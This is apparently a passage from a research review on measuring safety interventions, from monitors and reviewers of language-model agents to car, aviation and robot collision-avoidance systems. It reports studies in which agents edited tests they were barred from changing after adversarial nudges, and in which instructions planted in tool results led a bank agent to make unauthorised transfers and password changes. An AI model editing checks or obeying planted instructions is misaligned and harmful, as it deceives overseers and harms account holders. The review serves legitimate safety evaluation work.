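
The controls used for cars and robots also work for language-model agents, with some changes. In the no-action control, the agent's proposed tool call is executed. Random actions are a poor control because a tool call with arbitrary contents would nearly always fail, so any sensible review would beat it. Researchers therefore randomise the timing of the intervention, using a matched random control like the one in the robot-arm trials. If the intervention is a message, a neutral message in the same place shows how much of the effect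 comes from the interruption alone.

### A good failure detector that made agents worse

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, the critic, to predict whether an agent's run would fail. Given one step from a failing run and one from a successful run, the critic rated the step from the failing run as riskier about 94% of the time. When the predicted risk exceeded a threshold, the system undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, up to three times per run. The table shows how the agent Qwen-3-8B did on 100 questions from HotPotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents.

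| When the system intervened | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Never | 57.0% |
| At a random 20% of steps | 48.3% |
| At a random 50% of steps | 41.7% |
| As often as the critic, ignoring its predictions | 49.0% |
| Only after the fifth step | 53.0% |
| When the critic's risk exceeded 0.6 | 51.0% |
| When the critic's risk exceeded 0.7 | 54.0% |

At the 0.6 threshold, the critic beat the matched control by two points, which is well within chance for 100 questions. Every form of intervention did worse than leaving the agent alone, so comparing the critic only with random timing would have hidden the main result. Nearly all the harm came from interventions at the first steps, when the agent was about to give the right answer. The agent often dropped that answer and started searching unnecessarily.

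The score of another agent, MiniMax-M2.1, fell from 64.0% to between 34.7% and 38.5%, depending on the variant. In some variants, the system left the action in place and only added a warning. Removing the warning text raised Qwen-3-8B's score from 49.7% to 52.0% but lowered that of a third agent, GLM-4.7, from 71.0% to 68.7%. Both differences are small, but they don't support the idea that a warning is harmless at worst.

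Vasudev and colleagues explain such results with three rates. Let *p* be the share of tasks that the agent fails without intervention, *r* the share of those failures that the intervention turns into successes, and *d* the share of successes that it turns into failures. Then

change in success rate = *p* · *r* − (1 − *p*) · *d*

This is positive only if *p* exceeds *d*/(*r* + *d*). On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks done through text commands, a pilot with 50 tasks gave a failure rate of 89%, an *r* of 12% and a *d* of 56%. The failure rate is above the threshold of 82%, so the formula predicts a benefit. In the full test with 202 tasks, the success rate rose from 5.8% to at most 8.6%.

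The pilot's estimate of *d* is uncertain because it rests on few runs. A success rate of 10.7% suggests 16 successes in three rounds of 50 tasks, so a *d* of 56% would mean that nine successes became failures. Agents also vary from one attempt to the next. If every task had a 10.7% chance of success on each attempt, running the tasks again would turn 10.7% of failures into successes and 89.3% of successes into failures. The estimated change in the overall success rate would still be right on average, but much of *r* and *d* would be due to chance. Running the agent twice without the intervention would show how much its results vary.

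In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed most of this luck by branching runs from a saved state and having the model always choose its most probable next word. They left an ALFWorld agent with outdated or missing information, then let it continue in one branch and had it look at its surroundings again in the other. Looking again helped some runs succeed but caused others to fail. They used these pairs to train a rule that has the agent look again only when the expected benefit outweighs the risk. The rule raised successes from 211 to 220 in 300 new runs.

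*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses a related method to find the step that caused a failure. It has the same agent choose one step again and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. Such experiments are still rare. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures. One model found one paper that restored a state mid-run and continued with the same agent, and the other found three.

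### A coin toss at every decision

Restoring a state is difficult when an agent talks to real customers or changes a live database. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University study, avoids having to restore states by randomising interventions within each run. Health researchers already use this design, called a micro-randomised trial, to study interventions that people receive repeatedly.

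Their main example is τ-bench Retail, in which an agent handles requests from simulated customers of an online shop:

1. The agent proposes a tool call. The system holds the call back and records everything that has happened so far.
2. A coin toss decides whether the call runs directly or goes to review, with a probability of 1/2 for each.
3. In a review, the stronger model GPT-6 Luna approves the call, replaces it or suggests a question for the customer.
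4. The run continues, and the next proposed call gets a new coin toss. At the end, the benchmark records whether the agent completed the task correctly.

When a coin flip decides whether each call is reviewed, reviewed and unreviewed calls have similar histories on average, so a difference in final success can be attributed to the review. If a monitor chose the calls instead, it would mostly select suspicious ones, and runs with many reviews might then fail more often than others even if every review helped. The measured difference includes the effects of everything that follows from the review, such as a different conversation with the customer or a different number of later calls.

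### Three questions about the same review

The value of reviewing a call depends on what happens to the later ones. For a decision with history *h*, Sawarni and colleagues define the effect of intervening as

*b*(*h*; *π*) = E[*Y*(1; *π*) − *Y*(0; *π*) | *h*]

*Y*(1; *π*) is the final outcome if the intervention takes place now, *Y*(0; *π*) is the outcome if it does not, and *π* is the rule for all later interventions. They average this effect over a group *G* of decisions, for example all proposals to cancel an order. This leads to three quantities:

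- **τ(*G*; *g*)** is the average effect of one intervention when a coin continues to decide the later ones. The letter *g* stands for the coin-toss rule.
- **τ(*G*; 0)** is the average effect of one intervention when none follows.
- **Δ(*G*) = *V*(*π*_G) − *V*(*π*₀)** is the gain from a whole intervention policy. *V* is the expected outcome, *π*_G intervenes at every decision in the group, and *π*₀ never intervenes.

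An invented example shows why the effects of single interventions don't add up to the policy's gain. An agent makes three calls in every run and always fails without review. In one version, all three calls contain the same wrong order number, and reviewing any one of them corrects it in all three. In the other, each call contains a different mistake, so the run succeeds only if all three are reviewed.

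| | One review is enough | All three reviews are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of one review, later ones random | 25 points | 25 points |
| Average effect of one review, none later | 58 points | 8 points |
| Gain from reviewing all three calls | 100 points | 100 points |

When later reviews are random, a review changes the outcome in the first version only if the coin selects neither of the other two calls, which happens a quarter of the time. In the second version, a review changes the outcome only if the coin selects both other calls, which is equally likely. The three effects add up to 75 points in both versions, although the policy gains 100. If there are no later reviews, the effects add up to 175 points in the first version and 25 in the second.

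In real runs, a review can also change how many calls the agent makes, so a policy creates some decisions that never arose in the coin-toss runs and avoids some that did.

### From coin tosses to estimates

The coin-toss runs provide a direct estimate of τ(*G*; *g*). For each decision, Sawarni and colleagues calculate

*D* = *m*₁ − *m*₀ + 2*A*(*Y* − *m*₁) − 2(1 − *A*)(*Y* − *m*₀)

*A* is 1 if the coin chose the intervention and 0 if it didn't, *Y* is the final outcome, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are a statistical model's predictions of that outcome with and without the intervention. The factor 2 comes from the coin's probability of 1/2. If the model predicts a 60% chance of success with review and 50% without, and a reviewed run succeeds, *D* is 0.1 + 2 · 0.4, or 0.9. Single values like this are very inaccurate, but their average over the group is an unbiased estimate of the intervention's average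 effect. Poor predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, because the experimenters know the probability of each assignment.

The other two quantities are harder to estimate, because few runs happen to follow the policy in question. A run with ten proposed calls has a 1 in 1,024 chance of going through without any review. If all runs had ten calls, only about two of the 2,280 runs collected per agent would show what happens when nobody intervenes. The team therefore uses a structural nested mean model, in which the effect of an intervention is a weighted sum of recorded features, such as the tool involved and earlier errors. With this model, the team corrects each outcome for the later reviews that the policy would not have made. If the features leave out something that changes the effect, the estimates can be biased and their intervals misleading.

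All three quantities also rest on four assumptions:

- A sequence of interventions has the same effect whether a coin or a policy selects it.
- Given the recorded history, each assignment is independent of how the run would otherwise turn out, which the coin guarantees.
- Every choice that the policy makes had some chance of occurring in the experiment.
- Runs don't affect each other. This could fail in a real shop, for example if two agents try to sell the last item in stock.

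### What review did in the shop and on the phone

Sawarni and colleagues ran two agents ten times each on 228 τ-bench Retail tasks, half of them variants they had made. For the weaker agent, GPT-5 nano, review improved task success both for calls that read information and for calls that changed something. The 95% intervals for the effect were above zero for cancelling orders and changing items, but included zero for changing payments. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the effect was close to zero across all reading calls, but the interval for account-detail calls was above zero.

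They also checked the model's estimates of the policy gains against direct runs, which few studies of this kind can do. For GPT-5 nano, they chose nine policies, each of which reviews one type of call, and ran each policy 456 times. The model and the direct runs both gave positive gains for all nine. The two intervals overlapped for every policy, and the direct estimate was inside the model's interval for eight.

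This agreement is encouraging, but it would not reveal moderate errors. With 456 runs each for a policy and for never reviewing, and success rates near 50%, the difference has a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points either way. The nine positive gains also don't show that the nine types of call were good choices for review, because the comparison was with never reviewing, and a much stronger model checking GPT-5 nano's work might help almost anywhere. Comparing each policy with a random one that reviews the same number of calls would test whether the selection matters, and one could estimate the random policy's value from the same coin-toss data.

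The second benchmark, ToolSandbox, simulates a phone with contacts, messages and reminders. Each agent completed 3,096 runs, which were scored with partial credit. For GPT-5 nano, reviewing calls in the category "time and calculations" raised the score by 1.8 points, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 3.8. Within that category, reviewing the tool that builds a timestamp from a date and time raised the score by 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). For a rarely used tool that converts seconds into hours and minutes, the intervals ranged from substantial harm to substantial benefit.

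The timestamp result is tentative and worth following up. Its interval corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.02, but a Bonferroni correction for the 49 groups of calls requires 0.001 or lower. Sawarni and colleagues recommend testing such candidates in new randomised trials, with the comparisons chosen in advance.

### A harmful message and a neutral one

The third benchmark, ImpossibleBench, measures how an intervention can do harm. The agent, Qwen3.5 Flash, had to write code that passed a set of tests. In half of the runs, the tests contradicted each other, so the only honest response was to report the problem. The agent had up to six attempts and was not allowed to edit the tests. After each of the first five failures, a coin flip decided whether it received a neutral note or an adversarial one that encouraged it to edit the tests. Since the agent received a note either way, the comparison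 isolates the effect of the note's content.

The team ran 1,236 episodes and analysed the 1,218 with a recorded outcome. The table shows how much the adversarial note increased the share of episodes that ended in a rule violation.

| Situation when the note arrived | Increase in violations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After the first failed attempt | 3.3 points | 0.6 to 6.1 |
| One attempt left | 9.4 points | 2.9 to 15.9 |
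| Fewer than 50% of tests passing | 0.3 points | −1.7 to 2.2 |
| At least 80% of tests passing, but not all | 5.7 points | 2.3 to 9.2 |

Sawarni and colleagues conclude that the agent is easier to lead astray when it has few attempts left or has nearly finished. The evidence is stronger for the effect of being nearly finished. If we treat the estimates as independent, which is only roughly right, the *p*-value is about 0.008 for that effect (5.7 versus 0.3 points) and about 0.09 for the effect of having few attempts left (9.4 versus 3.3 points).

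The coin flip also doesn't make different situations comparable. An episode ends when the agent succeeds, reports the tests or breaks the rule, so only some episodes reach the last attempt. The larger effect on the last attempt may partly reflect which tasks last that long.

All three agents in the study are relatively small models. Stronger agents may benefit less from review because they make fewer mistakes, or they may respond to it in new ways.

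### Randomised continuations after a shared history

An experiment can also randomise once, between two continuations of the same history. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, did this with an adverse intervention that planted instructions in the results of an agent's tool calls. The agent, based on GPT-4.1 mini, worked in a simulated bank. The harm was an unauthorised transfer or password change, which Singh checked for in the final state of each account.

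Each of 48 histories began with 9, 12 or 16 tasks without the intervention. Each history then split into two branches, which received the same four further tasks. Random draws decided which branch got the planted instructions and which ran first.

| | Intervention active | Intervention inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transfers | 35 of 96 | 0 of 96 |
| Unauthorised password changes | 61 of 96 | 0 of 95 |
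| All violations | 96 of 192 | 0 of 191 |
| Bank tasks completed | 129 of 192 | 131 of 191 |

One run without the intervention timed out. Singh counted it as a violation, which makes the estimated effect as small as possible, and still found 1.98 more violations per four tasks with the intervention (95% interval 1.67 to 2.29). To calculate the interval, Singh treated the 48 histories as the independent observations, rather than the 383 completed tasks. The agent completed the ordinary bank tasks almost as often with the intervention as without it, so measuring only task success would have missed the harm.

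The effect is clear in this setting, but the experiment covered only one simulated bank, one model, one fixed intervention, two kinds of harm and twelve possible tasks. Every task also started in a fresh environment, so the experiment can't show whether instructions planted in one task affect what the agent does in later tasks.

### The last step at which harm is preventable

A monitor may recognise a dangerous run only after the agent has sent an email or deleted a file. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores each intervention by its timing. It marks three steps in every unsafe run: the signal *s*, where the risk first becomes visible; the boundary *b*, where the agent first violates its rules; and the last preventable step *h*, after which intervening can no longer avert the harm.

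Suppose an agent is preparing a salary report. It looks up an outside contractor's address at step 3, attaches the salary file to an email to that contractor at step 5, adds a greeting at step 6 and sends the email at step 7. Then *s* is 3, *b* is 5 and *h* is 7. The monitor judges each action before it runs, so stopping the agent at step 7 still prevents the email from being sent.

Gu and colleagues trained their monitor, StepSafe, with scores that change along the way:

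| Stage | Steps in the example | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the signal | 1 and 2 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| From the signal to just before the boundary | 3 and 4 | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| At the boundary | 5 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| After the boundary | 6 | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Last preventable step | 7 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

In the tests, an unsafe run counts as missed if the monitor doesn't intervene at or before *h*. A monitor that stopped every run at its first step would miss no unsafe runs, so the team also reports the percentage of safe runs that the monitor never interrupts. Youden's *J* is the sum of this percentage and the percentage of unsafe runs flagged at any point, minus 100. A monitor that flags runs at random scores zero, so the score has a built-in random control.

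| Monitor | Unsafe runs missed | Safe runs never interrupted | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 82.5% | 66.6 |
| StepSafe-8B | 21.7% | 74.8% | 54.4 |
| StepGuard | 32.7% | 78.5% | 46.2 |
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 34.7% | 30.8 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 75.6% | 48.7% | −7.6 |

ShieldAgent misses the fewest unsafe runs because it interrupts so many runs, including nearly two thirds of the safe ones. Qwen3Guard flags 43.7% of unsafe runs at some point but only 24.4% in time, a difference an ordinary detection score would not show.

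*J* doesn't measure whether the monitor intervened at the right moment. In 1,260 unsafe runs where the agent had acted at least once before *h*, StepSafe-8B intervened exactly at *h* in 29.3% and missed 10.9%, so it intervened earlier in the other 59.8%. Some of those early interventions may have been false alarms in runs that happened to become dangerous later, but they still count as prevention. A control that interrupts the same share of runs at a random step would show how often this happens by chance.

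A GPT-5.6 model produced the step labels, and a second model checked them. Nearly all the monitors have similar detection rates with these labels and with the benchmarks' own, which suggests that the labelled harm steps are not systematically too early.

The larger uncertainty is what an agent would do after being stopped. Gu and colleagues score monitors on recorded runs, so an intervention at step 7 counts as a success and the run ends there. A live agent might send the salary file by another route at step 8, much as the robot arm in the battery experiment kept returning to the forbidden zone after small corrections. The score therefore measures when the monitor intervenes, on the assumption that intervening works. An experimenter could test both by running the agent in a sandbox and, each time the monitor calls for a stop, tossing a coin to decide whether to block the action or let it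 through. Comparing the harm done by the end of these runs would show how much harm the stops prevent.

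## From staged emergencies to safety in use

Maguire and colleagues put an obstacle in the car's path in every CARLA scenario, so the module's 71% success rate applies only once an emergency has occurred. On most real drives there is no emergency, but the module can still raise a false alarm and take control of the car.

### The net effect on ordinary drives

Let *f*ₑ be the share of drives with an emergency and *g* the gain, meaning the success rate in emergencies with the module minus the success rate without it. Let *f*ₐ be the share of drives with a false alarm and *h* the probability that a false alarm causes a collision. Then

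net collisions prevented per drive = *f*ₑ · *g* − *f*ₐ · *h*

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the gain of 71 percentage points, which is the CARLA result at 20 km/h. Suppose one drive in 10,000 has an emergency and 1% of drives have a false alarm. A million drives would then include 100 emergencies and 10,000 false alarms.

| Share of false alarms that cause a collision | Collisions prevented | Collisions caused | Net effect per million drives |
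|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 71 | 20 | 51 fewer |
| 0.71% | 71 | 71 | none |
| 2% | 71 | 200 | 129 more |

The module does net harm once more than about 0.7% of false alarms cause a collision. In the last row, a perfect response would prevent only 29 more collisions, while halving false alarms would prevent 100.

The break-even point depends on what the car can do without the module and on how severe the crashes are. If the car's own collision avoidance already handled 60 of the 100 emergencies, the gain would be 11 points and the break-even point would be 0.11%. If instead the prevented crashes were on average five times as bad as the ones the module causes, the module could cause a collision in about 3.6% of false alarms and still break even.

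Neither *f*ₐ nor *h* is known for the CARLA module. Maguire and colleagues note that raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the module less cautious. About 360 normal images an hour would exceed even the 99.5% limit they calculated for one road. Requiring three high forecasts filters out isolated spikes but not a run of high errors, such as when the car passes an unfamiliar shop front. A false alarm leads to 1.5 seconds of trial and error with the pedals and steering, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 21 metres.

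The no-action and random-action controls can't fill this gap, because they ran only in emergencies and so provide information only about *g*. Suppose a second module responded to obstacles in the same way but also took over at every puddle. It would do just as well against the nine obstacles and have the same lead over both controls.

### Drives with nothing in the way

The missing test is a series of hazard-free runs with the module switched on. The car drives the same streets with other traffic around and the vending machine either on the pavement or removed. Each run is repeated from the same seed with the module switched off, so that experimenters can count the collisions the module causes. The streets should also contain harmless objects absent from the autoencoder's training data, because a trigger based on unfamiliarity will rarely fire on the roads it was trained on.

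By the 3/*n* approximation, showing that the module causes fewer than 71 collisions per million drives would take about 42,000 drives in which it causes none. Experimenters can instead estimate the false-alarm rate, *f*ₐ, and the collision rate per false alarm, *h*, separately. If 1,000 drives produce ten false alarms, the exact interval for *f*ₐ is 0.5% to 1.8%. Experimenters can then save the simulator's state at each false alarm and rerun the module's response in different traffic. About 420 responses without a collision would put *h* below 0.71%, but if they all start from the same ten alarms, they cover only ten situations.

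On real roads, engineers can run the trigger with the response disconnected and log every alarm. This measures the false-alarm rate without putting anyone at risk, but it doesn't show what the response would have done.

A US rule on emergency braking includes a small hazard-free test. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the federal code as of August 2026, applies to most cars built from September 2029. These cars must brake automatically in time to avoid hitting a stopped, slower or braking vehicle ahead. When they approach a steel plate of the kind that covers holes at roadworks, they must not add 0.25 g or more (about 2.5 metres per second squared) to the driver's own braking.

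The plate is a sensible choice because a large piece of metal can look like an obstacle to radar. But it is only one harmless object, so passing the test is little evidence of how often the system would raise false alarms in traffic. The rule's test conditions also exclude bridges and overhead signs, and parked vehicles or other stationary objects within 7.4 metres of the car's path. An oversensitive braking system might react to any of these on an ordinary street.

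### Alerts in harmless encounters

Aviation engineers have long measured unnecessary alerts. Katz and colleagues write that how often a collision avoidance system alerts pilots in encounters that are not dangerous is the main measure of whether it suits daily operations. Engineers also count advisories that reverse an earlier one or direct one aircraft to cross the other's altitude.

*What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (Stroeve, 2023) explains that evaluators use separate encounters to measure safety and alerts. To measure safety, they generate encounters in which the aircraft pass extremely close to each other. To measure alerts, they use radar recordings and generated encounters in which the aircraft come closer than air traffic control permits but stay clear of a near collision.

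Stroeve cites an estimate that pilots in core European airspace receive one resolution advisory every 7,259 flight hours. Combined with the airliner collision rate of one in 650 million flight hours and a 62-fold reduction in risk when both pilots follow TCAS, this implies roughly 1,500 advisories for each collision prevented. That number is accurate only to within an order of magnitude, since the figures come from different regions and pilots don't always respond. The other advisories weren't all mistakes, because the system has to act before anyone can be sure a collision is coming.

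Unnecessary alerts can also do harm indirectly. Katz and colleagues warn that they tire pilots and make them distrust the system, and a pilot who distrusts it may ignore a necessary advisory. In a survey of 3,800 pilots that Stroeve cites, pilots failed to follow an estimated 11% of advisories, most often because they could see the other aircraft. In radar data from around 20 large US airports, pilots appeared to respond to only 62% of initial advisories to climb or descend. Neither figure shows how much of this noncompliance is due to earlier false alarms. If false alarms do contribute, a high *f*ₐ also lowers *g*, and the net effect is worse than the formula predicts when *g* comes from a test in which pilots followed every advisory.

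The designers of ACAS X built this trade-off into its table of penalties, which assigns a very large penalty to a collision and a small one to each advisory. In a 2022 validation study that Stroeve cites, ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, was safer than TCAS and issued about 60% fewer advisories.

### Safe, but stuck

A count of collisions leaves out other bad outcomes. If the car avoids the vending machine by swerving into the oncoming lane and stopping there, the run counts as a success as long as no traffic is coming. After the 1.5 seconds, control returns to the policy, possibly with the car at an angle and in the wrong lane, a position that may be as unfamiliar to the policy as the obstacle was. A car that stops dead in its own lane can be hit from behind, which happened more often with the emergency braking rule that Hiratsuka and colleagues tested. Experimenters can also record whether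 the car left its lane, how close it came to other road users and whether it eventually reached its destination.

Stroeve (2025), in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, tests ACAS Xu, which advises remote pilots how to keep well away from other aircraft. In one simulation, two drones fly at the same speed on paths that cross at 45 degrees, and one pilot follows the guidance. That pilot's drone turns away, turns back towards its route as soon as the guidance allows, and has to turn away again. It stays at least 1.4 kilometres from the other drone but doesn't get past it. When it flies faster, it gets past after a detour of 10.6 kilometres. Both flights would be complete successes if measured only by near collisions. The result depends partly on how the pilot is simulated, because a real pilot might break the pattern by slowing down or passing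 behind.

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, August 2026) proposes that researchers report a robot's collision rate together with how often it resorts to its fallback. The paper's robot considers several possible movements. A fixed safety check removes those that would break a physical limit or cause a predicted collision, and a learned model ranks the rest. If no movement passes, the robot stops. If stopping doesn't resolve the situation, it backs up to an earlier position, then plans again, and finally asks a person for help.

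They tested the system in a simulator with 600 episodes per condition.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Collisions | Robot stuck | Fallback used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 54% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
| Safety check only | 55% | 4% | 17% | 11% |
| Ranking only | 59% | 9% | 10% | 0% |
| Safety check, random choice of movement | 31% | 7% | 22% | 12% |
| Safety check and ranking | 62% | 3% | 9% | 8% |

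A robot that chooses at random among the movements its safety check permits has fewer collisions than one that ranks movements without the check, though it completes barely half as many tasks. The safety check on its own prevents many collisions, but the robot gets stuck more often.

Zhong, Liu and Wang want researchers to report the frequency of each fallback step, since a brief stop is much less disruptive than a call for help. Their own table lists human interventions separately but combines the steps into one figure. Fallback frequency doesn't show how many fallbacks were unnecessary. An ideal selector, which always picked the movement with the best actual outcome, used the fallback in 8% of episodes as well. Hazard-free runs would separate needless fallbacks from useful ones.

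### The choice of scenarios and the simulator

The module's average gives the nine CARLA scenarios equal weight, but real emergencies don't occur in equal proportions. If nine out of ten real emergencies resembled the blue car on the bend, where the module succeeded in 45% of runs, and the rest resembled the green car, where it succeeded in 80%, its average success rate would be 48.5%. The break-even point for false alarms would fall from 0.71% to just under 0.5%.

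Simulators also simplify the world, and it is hard to tell in advance which simplifications matter. In 2023, Stroeve tested this for TCAS and a development version of ACAS Xa. Earlier studies had mostly simulated each encounter once with perfect sensors, then added a random error to the final vertical distance between the aircraft to allow for inaccurate altimeters. Stroeve instead used an agent-based simulation, in which sensors, avoidance systems and pilots are separate components that influence each other throughout the encounter. Stroeve simulated eight sets of 50,000 encounters, running each encounter 20 times with different random errors.

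A small altimeter error can change which advisory TCAS issues, but the older method assumes that it changes the outcome only by a similarly small distance. In one encounter, only one pilot responded to TCAS. In one run, TCAS advised that pilot to level off and then climb, and the aircraft passed 1,380 feet apart vertically. In another run with slightly different sensor errors, TCAS advised the pilot to keep descending and then to descend faster, and the aircraft passed 53 feet apart.

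The conventional estimates of near-collision probability were often too low. When aircraft turned or changed their vertical speed, altimeter errors alone made the estimates 5% to 7% too low for TCAS and 9% to 39% too low for ACAS Xa. The 39% underestimate amounts to only 26 near collisions per million encounters, because ACAS Xa almost always succeeded in the encounters it comes from.

The pilots' behaviour mattered far more. The table shows how many near collisions still occurred per million encounters that would have ended in one without either system.

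| Movement of the aircraft | TCAS, both pilots respond | ACAS Xa, both respond | TCAS, one responds | ACAS Xa, one responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight paths | 1 | 0 | 4,780 | 2,240 |
| Turns | 2,080 | 47 | 10,600 | 10,300 |
| Changes of vertical speed | 1,800 | 1,600 | 21,300 | 15,300 |
| Both | 3,930 | 3,430 | 33,300 | 39,800 |

In the last row, ACAS Xa has 13% fewer near collisions than TCAS if both pilots respond and 20% more if one doesn't. Conventional studies also leave out encounters in which neither pilot responds. If each pilot has a 10% chance of ignoring the first advisory and never reconsiders, those encounters alone add 10,000 near collisions per million. If the pilots follow most later advisories, the total from all causes falls to between 1,200 and 9,500, so in most cases the assumption about whether pilots reconsider affects the total more than the choice of system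 does.

Stroeve also simulated close encounters that would have ended safely without either system. Where aircraft both turned and changed their vertical speed, TCAS induced 338 near collisions per million of these harmless encounters and ACAS Xa induced 485. With responsive pilots, ACAS Xa leaves 500 fewer near collisions than TCAS per million dangerous encounters but causes 147 more per million harmless ones. It results in fewer near collisions overall only if harmless encounters are less than 3.4 times as common as dangerous ones. They could easily be more common than that, since aircraft can pass close to each other safely in many more ways than they can nearly collide.

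This doesn't make TCAS the better system, because ACAS Xa did better in both dangerous and harmless encounters when aircraft only turned, and most real encounters involve straight paths. Stroeve doesn't judge which system is better overall, since the encounters all took place at one altitude and didn't reflect the mix found in any real airspace.

### When a staged comparison can be trusted

The best argument for staged emergencies is that real ones are too rare to wait for. If one drive in 10,000 involved an emergency, it would take 1.8 million drives to collect the 180 emergencies that the module faced at 20 km/h. Airliners fly about 75 million hours a year, and at the current collision rate they collide about once every nine years. It would also be unethical to run the random-action control in real traffic.

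A comparison can also hold despite simulator errors if they affect every condition equally. Suppose real brakes are weaker than simulated ones, and both the module and random actions fail 1.2 times as often as they did at 20 km/h. Their failure rates rise from 29% and 76% to 35% and 91%, but the module still fails 38% as often as random actions. Its gain over no action drops from 71 points to 65. The ranking is therefore more likely than the absolute numbers to hold in the real world, but the net effect depends on the absolute numbers.

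The argument fails when an error affects the conditions differently. Rain or glare would distort the camera errors that guide the module, but random actions don't depend on the camera. For example, Stroeve found that in encounters with changes of vertical speed, ACAS Xa had 19% fewer near collisions than TCAS with the older way of handling altimeter errors, but 10% fewer when the same errors were simulated directly.

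Tuning can have a similar effect. Katz and colleagues describe a 15-month process in which the developers of ACAS X alternated between simulating the system and adjusting it. Stroeve suspects that such tuning may explain why the older method overestimated the performance of ACAS Xa more than that of TCAS, since a system optimised on one set of assumptions can depend on them. The 2025 paper therefore argues that tests for official approval must use different models from those used in design. The same caution applies to the CARLA module, because its developers set a threshold for each scenario, while random actions have no settings to tune.

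Flight tests provide a check on the simulations. During the development of ACAS Xa, engineers flew 279 scripted encounters and used the data to correct their simulation tools. Airline pilots then flew with the system across the United States for nine months, in whatever traffic they met. Collisions are far too rare to count in nine months, but that was long enough to find out how often the system's alerts disturb pilots on ordinary flights. The engineers changed the logic for traffic alerts as a result.
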